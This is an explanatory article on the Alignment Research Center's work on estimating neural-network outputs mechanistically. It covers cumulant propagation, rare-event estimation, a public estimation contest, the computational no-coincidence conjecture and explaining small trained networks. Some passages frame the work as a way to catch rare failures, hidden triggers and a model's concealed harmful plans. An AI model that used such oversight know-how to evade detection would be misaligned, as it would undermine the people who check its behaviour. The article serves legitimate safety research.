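Hermite polynomials are a sequence of polynomials beginning 1, *z*, *z*² − 1. Under the standard bell curve, each one is uncorrelated with the others. Expanding a function in these polynomials and stopping early gives the best approximation of that degree, in the sense of the smallest mean squared error. For the ReLU,

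$$\text{ReLU}(z) \approx 0.40 + 0.50\,z + 0.20\,(z^2 - 1) - 0.017\,(z^4 - 6z^2 + 3) + \dots$$

The first coefficient is the mean. The others determine how covariance passes through the activation function. If two neurons have standard normal totals with covariance ρ, the covariance of their outputs is

$$0.25\,\rho + 0.080\,\rho^2 + 0.0066\,\rho^4 + \dots$$

At width 256, two different neurons in the first layer typically have a correlation of around 1/16. The three terms are then about 0.016, 0.0003 and 0.0000001, so an estimator can stop after two. The same formula with ρ = 1 gives the variance of a neuron's output, but there the sum converges slowly to 0.34. Stopping after two terms gives 0.33, and widening the network doesn't reduce this error.

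Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. They expand powers of the activation function, such as its square, as well as the function itself. With *K* = 2, for instance, they calculate the variances exactly under the bell curve and approximate only the covariances between different neurons. If *K* is odd, they also keep one number that summarises the cumulants of order *K* + 1. For *K* = 1, this is the sum of all the variances.

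When Wu and colleagues removed both of these details, the error stopped shrinking as the network grew wider, and the method no longer kept up with sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that ARC found them only because it had made beating sampling its research goal.

### The two theorems

One run of the network takes about *n*² operations per layer, because each weight matrix has *n*² entries. Sampling needs 1/ε² runs for a mean squared error of about ε², so it takes about *n*²/ε² operations in total.

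Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with a fixed number of layers, as the width *n* grows. The first shows that cumulant propagation reaches an error of order ε² in time of order *n*²/ε², which matches sampling up to a constant factor. The second shows that, when ε² is at most a constant times 1/*n*², a faster version needs time of order *n*/ε², which is *n* times less than sampling.

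The speedup comes from storing the cumulants more compactly. A full table of third-order cumulants at width 256 has 16.8 million entries. The factorized algorithm writes such a table as a combination of smaller tables and keeps it in that form through every step of the calculation. For *K* of 3 or more, it gives the same answer as the basic algorithm with about *n* times less work.

The requirement on ε means that the larger gain is proved only for fairly precise estimates. At width 256, sampling would need about 65,000 runs to reach an ε² of 1/*n*². Constants aside, the estimator reaches the same precision with the compute of about 256 runs.

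Both theorems assume independent Gaussian weights, polynomial activation functions, and an ε that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. The ReLU is not a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend the proofs to it. Since the constants can depend on depth, the theorems don't establish how wide a network of a given depth must be before the estimator outperforms sampling.

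Each estimate is for one particular network, but the accuracy guarantee holds only on average over random weights. Physicists call an average over inputs with fixed weights a quenched average, and an average over both inputs and weights an annealed average. Most mathematical work on wide random networks studies annealed averages.

The average error limits how often the method can fail badly, since at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average. But this doesn't protect against failure on a network chosen by a person or a training process, which could easily be in that 1%.

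### Width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five random draws of the weights for each setting. They estimated the true averages from about 17 billion sampled inputs per network, far more than any estimator's compute budget would have allowed. They then compared each estimator's squared error with the error sampling would have for the same number of arithmetic operations.

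| Hidden layers, at width 256 | Best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Better at low orders, worse once *K* reaches 4 |

With four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo, which replaces random inputs with a more evenly spread set, but it improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. The results were similar for two other activation functions, including the widely used GELU.

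Operation counts somewhat overstate the new method's efficiency. Cumulant tables are symmetric, and Wu and colleagues did not count the redundant half of the arithmetic, although their program still did it. In running time, their algorithms often do worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center attributes this to not having seriously optimised the code, which is plausible because most of the time is spent on operations that make up a small share of the total count.

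The method deteriorates with depth because each layer adds its own approximation error and passes on the errors of the layers before it. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most

$$c_K \left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

where *c_K* depends only on *K*. Ignoring the constants, raising *K* by one makes the error *n*/*L* times smaller and the calculation *n* times more expensive. Sampling with *n* times as many runs would make its error *n* times smaller, so every extra order loses ground to sampling by a factor of *L*. At width 256 with eight layers, an extra order costs 256 times as much and reduces the error only 32-fold. Widening the network would restore the advantage, but if depth grows in proportion to width, *L*/*n* never shrinks.

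Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling for random networks when depth and width grow together, or when width is fixed and the required error keeps shrinking. At small widths, adding higher-order cumulants can make the estimate worse.

### Rare events in random networks

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if a neuron's total input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. The networks had four hidden layers of width 256, with the threshold in the last. The probability varied with the random weights, so they sorted 205 cases by true probability into seven ranges, each spanning a factor of ten.

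The estimator tracked cumulants up to the third order and used about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs could detect probabilities down to about 1 in 5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. For probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, the estimator's relative error was under 30%. At that probability, sampling with 5,695 runs would typically be off by ten times the probability itself, and it would need about 6 million runs to get within 30%. The estimator beat sampling and three other baselines down to probabilities almost 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

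This result goes beyond the matching sampling principle, under which an estimator can meet the accuracy requirement for a rare event by answering 0. Here an answer of 0 would have had a relative error of 100%. However, the 30% figure is a root mean square over the networks in a range, so the error on individual networks could have been larger. According to the Alignment Research Center's summary, the algorithm "sometimes" achieves this error.

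The events also suited the method. Each occurs when a quantity with a nearly bell-shaped distribution exceeds 3, so means, covariances and third cumulants contain most of the information that determines the tail. A trigger that a network learned in training might have almost no effect on these statistics. Wu and colleagues also trained a small network against their estimates, as a first step towards using the method to remove rare failures.

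### Deduction and projection

Cumulant propagation is an example of what the Alignment Research Center calls a deduction–projection estimator. It alternates between a deduction step, which calculates exactly how the next stage of a computation changes a description, and a projection step, which simplifies the result. Without the projection step, the description would grow exponentially.

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center applied the same method to three problems that look unrelated to neural networks. Each asks for the average of a product of random factors,

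$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x, c_1)\, f(x, c_2) \cdots f(x, c_m)\big]$$

where the estimator knows the random objects *c*₁, …, *c_m* and has to average over *x*.

In the halfspace problem, each *c* is a random direction and *f* is 1 if *x* lies on the positive side of *c*. The average is the share of space on the positive side of every direction, which is also the probability that all the neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are active.

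In 3-SAT, *x* sets a list of variables to true or false. Each *c* is a clause such as "*a* or *b* or not *d*", and *f* is 1 if the clause holds. The average is the share of settings that satisfy every clause. The third problem is the permanent of a random table, where *x* chooses one entry from each row without repeating a column, and the factors are the chosen entries. If the entries are random signs, the products for different choices are uncorrelated and it is trivial to match sampling, so ARC worked on a version in which the products are correlated.

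A two-clause example shows how projection works. A clause of three variables holds for 7/8 of all settings, so the presumption of independence estimates that 49/64 of settings satisfy both clauses. If the clauses are "*a* or *b* or *c*" and "*a* or *d* or *e*", the true share is 50/64, because any setting that makes *a* true satisfies both. An estimator can compute this share exactly while storing only how each single variable affects the first clause.

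If the second clause is instead "*a* or *b* or *d*", it shares two variables with the first. The true share is then 52/64, but the same estimator would return 51/64. The missing 1/64 comes from the joint effect of *a* and *b*, which the estimator does not track. In a large random formula, few pairs of clauses overlap in this way, so leaving out these joint effects usually adds little error.

ARC's estimator ranks the features of a partial product by how strongly a random draw of the remaining factors would typically respond to them, and it keeps the top ones. Since the factors come from a known distribution, computing this ranking is a linear algebra problem. Errors in the sketch of the product so far don't matter if the remaining factors would average them out. The highest-ranked feature the estimator leaves out sets a limit on the error.

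For halfspaces and 3-SAT, the resulting estimators match or beat sampling, up to factors that grow only logarithmically. The method for permanents compares less well with sampling. These problems are highly symmetric, which makes the ranking possible to calculate, but trained networks have no comparable symmetry.

### Always beating sampling

ARC also asked whether some mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better than sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported the answer on 4 December in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. They sum an estimator's squared errors over increasing budgets. The squared error of sampling after *N* runs is proportional to 1/*N*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though very slowly, reaching about 14 after a million terms and 28 after a trillion. An estimator whose squared errors have a finite sum must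 therefore beat sampling, but a speedup that grows like a logarithm is enough.

Hilton and colleagues found mechanistic estimators with this property for several problems. One estimates the share of variable assignments that satisfy a random formula like those in 3-SAT, with clauses of any fixed length. Another handles products of large random matrices. A third estimates the covariance produced by a chain of linear operations, and works even for the worst choice of operations.

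Hilton and colleagues had hoped that such an estimator would exist for every problem with random parameters. Just as they were about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture in which the estimator can only query a random function. Extending it to ordinary computation may require a standard assumption that certain problems are hard. They say the counterexample doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator only to do as well as sampling.

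The loss matters mainly because "mechanistic" lacks a definition. If a mechanistic estimator could always beat sampling by this measure, ARC could have searched for estimators that beat sampling, an exactly defined goal that AI systems could work on. Even then, beating sampling would not have been the same as being mechanistic, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often pass the same test by running the network on evenly spread inputs. The work took about a person-year, which ARC now considers a strategic mistake, mainly because it could have predicted that AI systems would soon be able to solve such a formal problem.

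### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms for random networks, which it acknowledged "break down as the depth grows". ARC ran the challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, starting with a warm-up round that opened on 28 May. Contestants submitted programs that received the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average output of each neuron in its last layer. The organisers compared these estimates with averages over a very large number of samples.

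| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width × hidden layers | 256 × 8 | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 |
| Depth divided by width | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Prize money | none announced | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The budget in every round allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. A contestant's score was the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, and lower was better. In the later rounds, that share was counted as at least 10%. Plain sampling gets about the same score at any share above that minimum, because halving the number of runs doubles the squared error and halves the share of the budget used. If a program exceeded the budget on a network, its estimates for that network were replaced with zeros.

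Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and the organisers encouraged them to use language models. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that $10,000 of the Phase 1 money would go to the best algorithmic idea and the rest would be split among the three best scores. Phase 2 offered twice as much in each category. For the Phase 2 prizes, each team named one entry, which the organisers would rerun on new, unseen networks instead of relying on public scores.

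ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. The contest can't refute that prediction, because better algorithms than the entries could exist, but it does show which approach was ahead after hundreds of people had worked on the problem for some months.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. One popular idea used the fact that doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, so an estimator only needs to average over directions. Several teams ran the network on a fixed set of 66,048 very evenly spread directions, called a Kerdock design. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reported a score 4.2 times better than plain sampling with this approach. Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box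 Estimation Challenge*, combined a structured set of inputs with a formula for the early layers and scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times better than plain sampling.

Both approaches avoid drawing inputs at random, but they still run the network on some inputs and assume that the rest behave similarly, which ARC's definition of a mechanistic estimate excludes. Among the contestants who avoided this, Pepper (*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, 2026) passed cumulant-like statistics through all 32 layers and used machine learning to fill in the terms that took too much computation to calculate.

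*predicting a network without running*, by jamesrahenry, a contestant who placed 133rd of 311, surveys the published methods. One team replaced the approximations in the standard formula-based approach with the true values to measure how good the approach could become. Even this ideal version would have placed only about fifth. The survey also reports that multiplying a formula's answer by about 0.992 reduced the score threefold, an empirical trick that nobody could explain.

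The survey is also incomplete, because many of the best entrants never described their methods. Before the Phase 1 ranking was final, the organisers removed two entries with scores about a thousand times better than any published technique could explain. The entry that then led the public board still scored about five times better than the evenly spread directions should have allowed.

jamesrahenry also measured where formulas and sampling break even. The depth at which sampling takes over rose from about 24 layers at width 64 to more than 48 at width 1,024. Phase 1's networks fell almost exactly on the boundary, where small improvements to sampling could decide the contest. For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

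The most detailed account of a Phase 2 entry is *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, a contestant who was about tenth on the public leaderboard in September. At this size, the third-order algorithm from the May paper needed 3.7 times the permitted budget. 504aldo compressed the third-order cumulants that arose in early layers, so that the algorithm needed only a quarter of the budget. It scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, more than 200 times better than sampling, which scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

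This entry estimates a network's output without running that network, but its method is partly empirical. Tracking the fourth-order cumulants required too much computation, but 504aldo noticed that an important part of them was roughly proportional to the covariances in each layer. Using this pattern halved the error. The pattern's constants come from a fit to eight other random networks, and why it holds is an open question. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

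Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November. The prizes depend on the private re-run, so the September leaderboard doesn't determine the winners. The leader in September had a score about half of 504aldo's and had not disclosed a method. The best documented refinements in Phase 1 had gained a factor of seven, so an estimate more than 400 times better than sampling is unlikely to rely mostly on sampling. 504aldo guessed that the leading entries kept more fourth-order information with much less computation, in a form that nobody had yet published.

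## From random networks to trained ones

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the higher-order cumulants it drops are small there. They are not guaranteed to stay small after training, which selects weights for performance. The best-performing weights may align the neurons' contributions so that a dropped term becomes the most important one.

A network with one very wide hidden layer of random weights can approximate almost any function of its inputs when only its second layer of weights, which combines the hidden neurons into a single output, is trained. If such a network has four independent standard normal inputs and training makes its output equal to *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄, the output has mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant 0, like a standard normal variable, but its fourth cumulant is 3⁴ − 3 = 78 instead of 0. An estimator that tracks only the first three cumulants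 would put the chance of an output above 10 at about 10⁻²³, while the true chance is more than one in 100,000.

ARC said in 2025 that it didn't expect cumulant propagation to work on networks of this kind, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. But the failure in the example has a short explanation, which is that the total is a product of four independent inputs. Anyone who knows this can calculate the right answer. ARC's plan for trained networks depends on its belief that such an explanation always exists.

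### The no-coincidence principle

The belief comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians are often confident of unproved statements. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* retells one of his examples. Nobody has proved that all ten digits appear equally often in π, yet almost every mathematician believes it. If 11% of the digits were 3s, that would be an outrageous coincidence, and mathematicians would expect to find a reason for it. They see no sign of one, so they conclude that the digits are balanced.

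ARC applies the same reasoning to neural networks. A trained network makes far fewer errors than a random network of the same design. This is a very surprising fact about a long piece of arithmetic, so something in the structure of the weights should explain it.

ARC's version is stronger than Gowers's because it also limits the length of the explanation. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025), who worked at ARC until January 2025, calls the principle the cornerstone of the programme. In the stronger form, as Matolcsi gives it, the explanation of a surprising statement is not much longer than the statement itself when written in the right formal language. Matolcsi finds this dubious but at least somewhat plausible.

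In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano separates whether explanations exist from how hard they are to find. He imagines simulating billiard balls, or running a search algorithm that should succeed 1% of the time but succeeds 99% of the time. People are often surprised by such experiments, but he says that in essentially every case they have eventually understood the result well enough to predict it. He therefore thinks it very likely that explanations of neural networks exist. He puts the odds at less than 50–50 that an explanation can be found without much more effort than it took to find the phenomenon.

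The historical record is good evidence for the principle, but it may make the principle look stronger than it is. Mathematicians mostly study phenomena that one person can notice and describe. Training finds patterns spread over billions of weights, and nobody has a comparable record for those.

### The computational conjecture

Nobody can prove or refute a principle about "outrageous coincidences" without defining the term. In February 2025 ARC proposed a precise version about reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. The circuit as a whole therefore only rearranges its possible inputs.

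Let *C* be a reversible circuit that takes 3*n* bits and returns 3*n* bits. Let *P*(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture holds that there is a polynomial-time algorithm *V*, the verifier, which receives a reversible circuit *C* and an advice string π and for which both of the following are true:

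- For every *C* that has the property *P*, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, such that *V*(*C*, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, no such π exists.

"Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the size of the circuit, the usual standard for efficient computation. ARC's suggested random circuit has *n*² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3*n* wires into groups of three and passes each group through a gate chosen from the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits.

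To see why *P* counts as a coincidence, treat a random circuit as a completely random shuffle. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of landing on an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is

$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

For *n* = 10 the circuit has 30 wires, and about a million inputs end in ten zeros. One would expect 1,024 of them to give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

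Some circuits do have *P*. A circuit that flips every bit has it for an obvious reason, since it turns the final zeros into ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with *P* has a reason that fits into a short string, and a single program can check all such reasons.

It is an open question whether a deep random circuit behaves like a random shuffle. Gowers conjectured that no efficient observer could tell the two apart. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) describes this as still wide open, since a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP. ARC's conjecture requires much less, only that circuits with the property *P* are rare. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, credit a 2025 result by Gay and colleagues with establishing this rarity. The result shows that a random reversible circuit's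 outputs on different inputs are nearly independent.

ARC reached this formulation after two failures. It first considered circuits that return one bit, with "always outputs 1" as the coincidence. Deep ordinary random circuits mostly compute a constant, so always returning 1 is no surprise, and a verifier could succeed without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. ARC then tried circuits that turn 2*n* bits into *n* bits, with "never outputs all zeros" as the coincidence. Sampling doesn't help there, because all-zero outputs can be too rare to find, but random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions, whereas reversible ones do, as far as ARC knows.

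### Why the conjecture asks for less than proof

If the verifier could never accept a circuit that lacks the property, the advice would be a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Few complexity theorists believe that equality, which would mean that every true statement of the form "no input does this" has a short proof that a computer could check quickly.

ARC shows the link by starting from any circuit *D* that takes *n* bits and returns a single bit. It builds a reversible circuit on three blocks of *n* bits that leaves its input unchanged if *D* returns 1 on the first block, and otherwise flips every bit in the last block. An input ending in *n* zeros therefore keeps those zeros only if *D* returns 1 on its first block. So the new circuit has *P* exactly when *D* never returns 1, and a short proof that it has *P* would also be a short proof that *D* never returns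 1.

The conjecture avoids this by letting the verifier make mistakes on up to 1% of random circuits. Some mistakes are unavoidable, as with a circuit that leaves its first *n* bits untouched and scrambles the other 2*n* with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ different inputs to the scrambled part matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends in *n* zeros, so the circuit has *P* with probability about 1/e (37%). When it does, the untouched bits are the only structure that could be given as a reason. The verifier has to accept that reason, so it will also accept the other 63% of such circuits, which lack *P*. This does little harm, because random circuits almost never leave a third of their bits untouched.

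*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies versions of itself with an arbitrarily small error rate. However, a polynomial-time verifier cannot get the error rate below one divided by the number of circuits of a given size unless NP equals coNP, because an error rate that low would mean no errors at all.

The conjecture also looks hard to settle. Refuting it would mean proving that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP, because if NP equaled coNP, there would be a verifier that made no mistakes and the conjecture would be true. ARC suspects that the conjecture is unprovable if true, because one can't rule out that some circuit has *P* by sheer luck. No proof or refutation is known as of December 2026, but that isn't evidence either way, given how hard both would be.

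ARC says that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable and look for a new research direction. A proof would mean less, because the verifier might rely on something other than structure. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason. The conjecture is also only about whether advice exists, not how to find it.

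### Wide networks in place of circuits

Dunbar and Aaronson, at the University of Texas at Austin, looked for a version about neural networks. They first needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise patterns in the outputs would not be very surprising.

Their main result is that very wide random networks have this property exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve. The ReLU doesn't meet this condition, because it is never negative and averages 0.40. If two inputs to a random ReLU network are uncorrelated, their correlation is 0.32 after one application of the ReLU, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. A deep ReLU network therefore treats nearly all inputs alike. Subtracting 0.40 from the ReLU makes correlations shrink instead, so a correlation of 0.5 falls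 to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 after one, two and three applications. The tanh function, an S-shaped curve centred on zero, already meets the condition.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state the conjecture for random tanh networks with *n* inputs, *n* outputs, width *n* and depth proportional to log *n*. The property *P* is now that no input of +1s and −1s makes all *n* outputs negative. As before, the conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier accepts every network with *P* when given suitable advice of polynomial length but, for 99% of random networks, rejects whatever advice it is given.

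As written, however, the property doesn't look rare. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making all *n* outputs negative, so a random network has one input that does this on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have none by chance, and the verifier can't accept all of those and also reject 99% of networks. Requiring only the first *n*/2 outputs to be negative would fix this, because a random network would then have 2^(*n*/2) such inputs on average, and having none would again be an outrageous coincidence.

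The paper takes no position on whether the conjecture is true. Its theorem ignores some effects that matter in narrow networks. It also leaves a dependence between outputs that shrinks only polynomially with width, while for reversible circuits the dependence is exponentially small. A random tanh network is closer to a language model than a circuit of three-bit gates is, but it is still random, and the conjecture about it is as open as ARC's.

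### Weights that hide their structure

Even if an explanation of a finished network exists, it may be impossible to recover, because someone could in principle have scrambled the weights like any other program. This kind of scrambling is called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and compute the same function, no efficient method could tell their scrambled versions apart. The Alignment Research Center concedes that ordinary analysis of such weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

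This doesn't contradict the no-coincidence principle. A scrambled network still has a short explanation, namely the original program and the random choices used to scramble it. But finding that explanation from the weights could take too long for any computer.

There is no particular reason to think that ordinary training scrambles weights as thoroughly as obfuscation does. The obfuscation argument still matters because ARC wants a method that works for every network, and obfuscation rules out any such method that is given only the final weights.

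ARC's answer is the "train and explain" approach, in which the explanation should gain each piece of structure as the network learns it. ARC gives the example of a model that learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better and also destroy the ozone layer. If the model's harmful plan depends on that fact, an estimator without it would miss the harm, but one that acquired it at the same time as the model could count the plan as a catastrophe.

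Mike Winer, the ARC researcher who set out this plan, thinks it is very loosely correct to describe it as training a second model that is honest by construction. The developer would probably use this second, mechanistic model to align the neural network, then deploy the network because it performs better.

The approach only helps a developer who controls training, not someone who downloads finished weights. It also assumes that the explaining algorithm can keep up with training using a similar amount of compute, and Christiano puts the odds of this at less than 50–50.

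### Explanation as compression

ARC hasn't settled on what an explanation should look like, but its best guess in 2026 was a compressed description of the network. The standard measure of how far something can be compressed is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A very short program can print a million zeros, but printing a million random digits takes a program about as long as the digits themselves.

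Any strange property makes a network compressible in this sense. Suppose only one in 2⁵⁰ settings of the weights has the property. A program could list those settings, and identifying the network by its position in the list would take 50 fewer bits than writing out its weights. But the program might have to run for longer than the age of the universe, so ARC cares about descriptions that a computer can unpack in a reasonable time.

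Compression alone also doesn't separate structure from noise. A random string can't be compressed, even though the only important fact about it is that it's random. A related measure, sophistication, avoids this problem by counting only the part of the description that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. For a trained network, the explanation would specify a distribution of weights from which the network looks like an ordinary draw. A network that is very unusual among random ones would then be a typical member of another family, and ARC already has methods for typical members of some families.

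In 2025 ARC sketched how an estimator could use this. Researchers would first build an estimator that works without advice on any network that can't be compressed efficiently. For every other network, the advice would be a much shorter program that quickly rebuilds the weights. The estimator would check that the program does this, then analyse the program instead of the weights. ARC hoped that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also allow further compression, so the shortest program would contain none. But it said it was unclear whether researchers could learn the compressed program while the network trains.

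AlphaZero, an AI system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, illustrates the difficulty. It learned from no outside data, so a few pages of code and a random seed determine its weights. But rebuilding the weights from that code means repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests that the advice might have to be a series of programs, each longer than the last and faster to run. A description of a training process might turn out to be much the same as a record of watching one, though Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand the connection.

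Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked and attributes this to the lack of "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". Winer thinks good toy examples would be very valuable, and that continued failure to find them would be a major warning sign.

### Two-layer networks with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious work on trained weights concerns networks like the one at the start of this section, with a very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and a trained second layer. ARC wanted an estimator that matches sampling for every setting of the second layer, with the error averaged over the random first layer. It also wanted a way to produce the advice the estimator needs from the record of training, in time proportional to the length of that record.

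The method starts from the total that the network computes just before its final activation function. This total is approximately a polynomial in the inputs and can be written in terms of Hermite polynomials, with the coefficients of each degree forming a table. In the example, the function *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ is a single term of degree four. Each cumulant of the total is a sum over all the ways of linking copies of these tables, so the calculation would give the fourth cumulant of 78 no matter how small the lower-order cumulants were.

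The estimator still needs the tables and a way to add up the infinite sum. It receives the tables as advice, and they fit within the permitted length as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of sampling runs the estimator is competing with. ARC believes an algorithm could learn the tables alongside the weights. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. For merely large hidden layers ARC needed a faster method, and in 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete progress towards one.

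None of the posts that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed on its website in November 2026 contains a full solution. A full solution would still cover only a narrow case, because training changes every layer of a realistic network. ARC warned that the algorithm might be too complicated to beat sampling in practice.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

The other work on trained networks starts with small models and aims to explain them completely. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC had spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These recurrent networks read the numbers one at a time and use the same weights to update their hidden neurons after each.

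| Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | wrong about once in 13,000 | complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less complete |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial |

In ARC's sense, explaining a network means deducing its accuracy from its weights. The 10-weight network's answer depends on the sign of the difference between its two output scores. This difference has the form *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive and depend on which region the inputs are in. In most regions the network is right whatever the exact values are. In the two regions where the inputs can be nearly equal, *a*₀ and *a*₁ agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only in a thin wedge of inputs. The size of the wedge gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.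 Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

This explanation totals about 40 bits under surprise accounting. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, checking which number is larger in four of the regions adds 4, and the two close matches add 11 each. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is as small as the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard, since training probably had to find both close matches.

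This method amounts to checking every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the 32-weight network, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and the method roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. For the 432-weight network, checking regions is infeasible.

ARC instead looked for neurons whose function it could identify. One neuron approximately stores the largest number up to the previous step, and another stores how much the newest number raised that maximum. Three others track maxima measured relative to the newest number, and two of these maxima leave out one earlier number. ARC extended this leave-one-out idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that reaches 99% accuracy. But it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one. Its analysis covered only five of the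 trained network's sixteen neurons, most of the other eleven are more densely connected, and ARC had no account of how the approximation errors add up. It therefore could not use this analysis to produce a competitive estimate of the trained network's 95.3% accuracy.

ARC posed an open challenge to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy mechanistically, as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. To exclude lucky guesses, the method has to work on average over versions of the network with noise added to the weights. At least two readers have since described more of the circuit, but they relied partly on patterns in observed activations, which a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce from the weights.

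The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says success on most of the larger models in the collection would be a major research breakthrough. These networks have a few hundred weights and do tasks that are easy for any language model, so the gap between them and models with trillions of weights is enormous. The comparison is a little unfair to the programme, because ARC analysed these networks largely by hand, as a warm-up, and expects any method that scales to be an algorithm, though no such algorithm exists yet even for a network with 432 weights.

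By 2026 ARC at least had a clearer idea of what it would be looking for. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that year, a researcher who had returned to ARC described a single explanation for the whole network, learned during training. A network with a trillion weights would get an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters, which the estimator could use to answer typical questions about the network. The estimator would compute unstructured details itself, and more computing time would give better answers. ARC had previously expected to choose which parts of a network's behaviour were worth explaining, but had no good rule for choosing.

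### Inputs from the real world

All of these networks receive inputs from an explicitly specified distribution. For a deployed model, developers know the distribution of what people type only through examples. ARC accepts learning about the inputs from data, as long as the analysis of the network itself stays mechanistic.

The gain from this division can be large. Suppose a network's inputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0, and the network fails whenever the input exceeds 3. The true failure rate is 0.135%. Counting the failures among 10,000 example inputs gives a typical error of about 27% of that rate. Using the same examples to estimate the mean, and then calculating the probability that an input exceeds 3, gives a typical error of about 3% of the rate. Counting would need nearly 70 times as many examples to be as accurate.

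The calculation's accuracy depends on how closely the inputs follow a bell curve. If the real distribution has more extreme values, the estimate will be too low, and more examples won't correct it unless the assumed family of distributions includes the real one. Winer proposes much more flexible families, such as all the distributions that a generative diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, could produce from random noise.

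According to the same 2026 comment, ARC would learn about the inputs by fitting a flexible model to the data, much as developers train neural networks now. It would aim to learn at least every fact about the environment that the AI system could have learned from its own training. The network's behaviour would then have to follow from those facts by deduction. One of Matolcsi's main objections concerns whether facts about the world can be separated from facts about the network.

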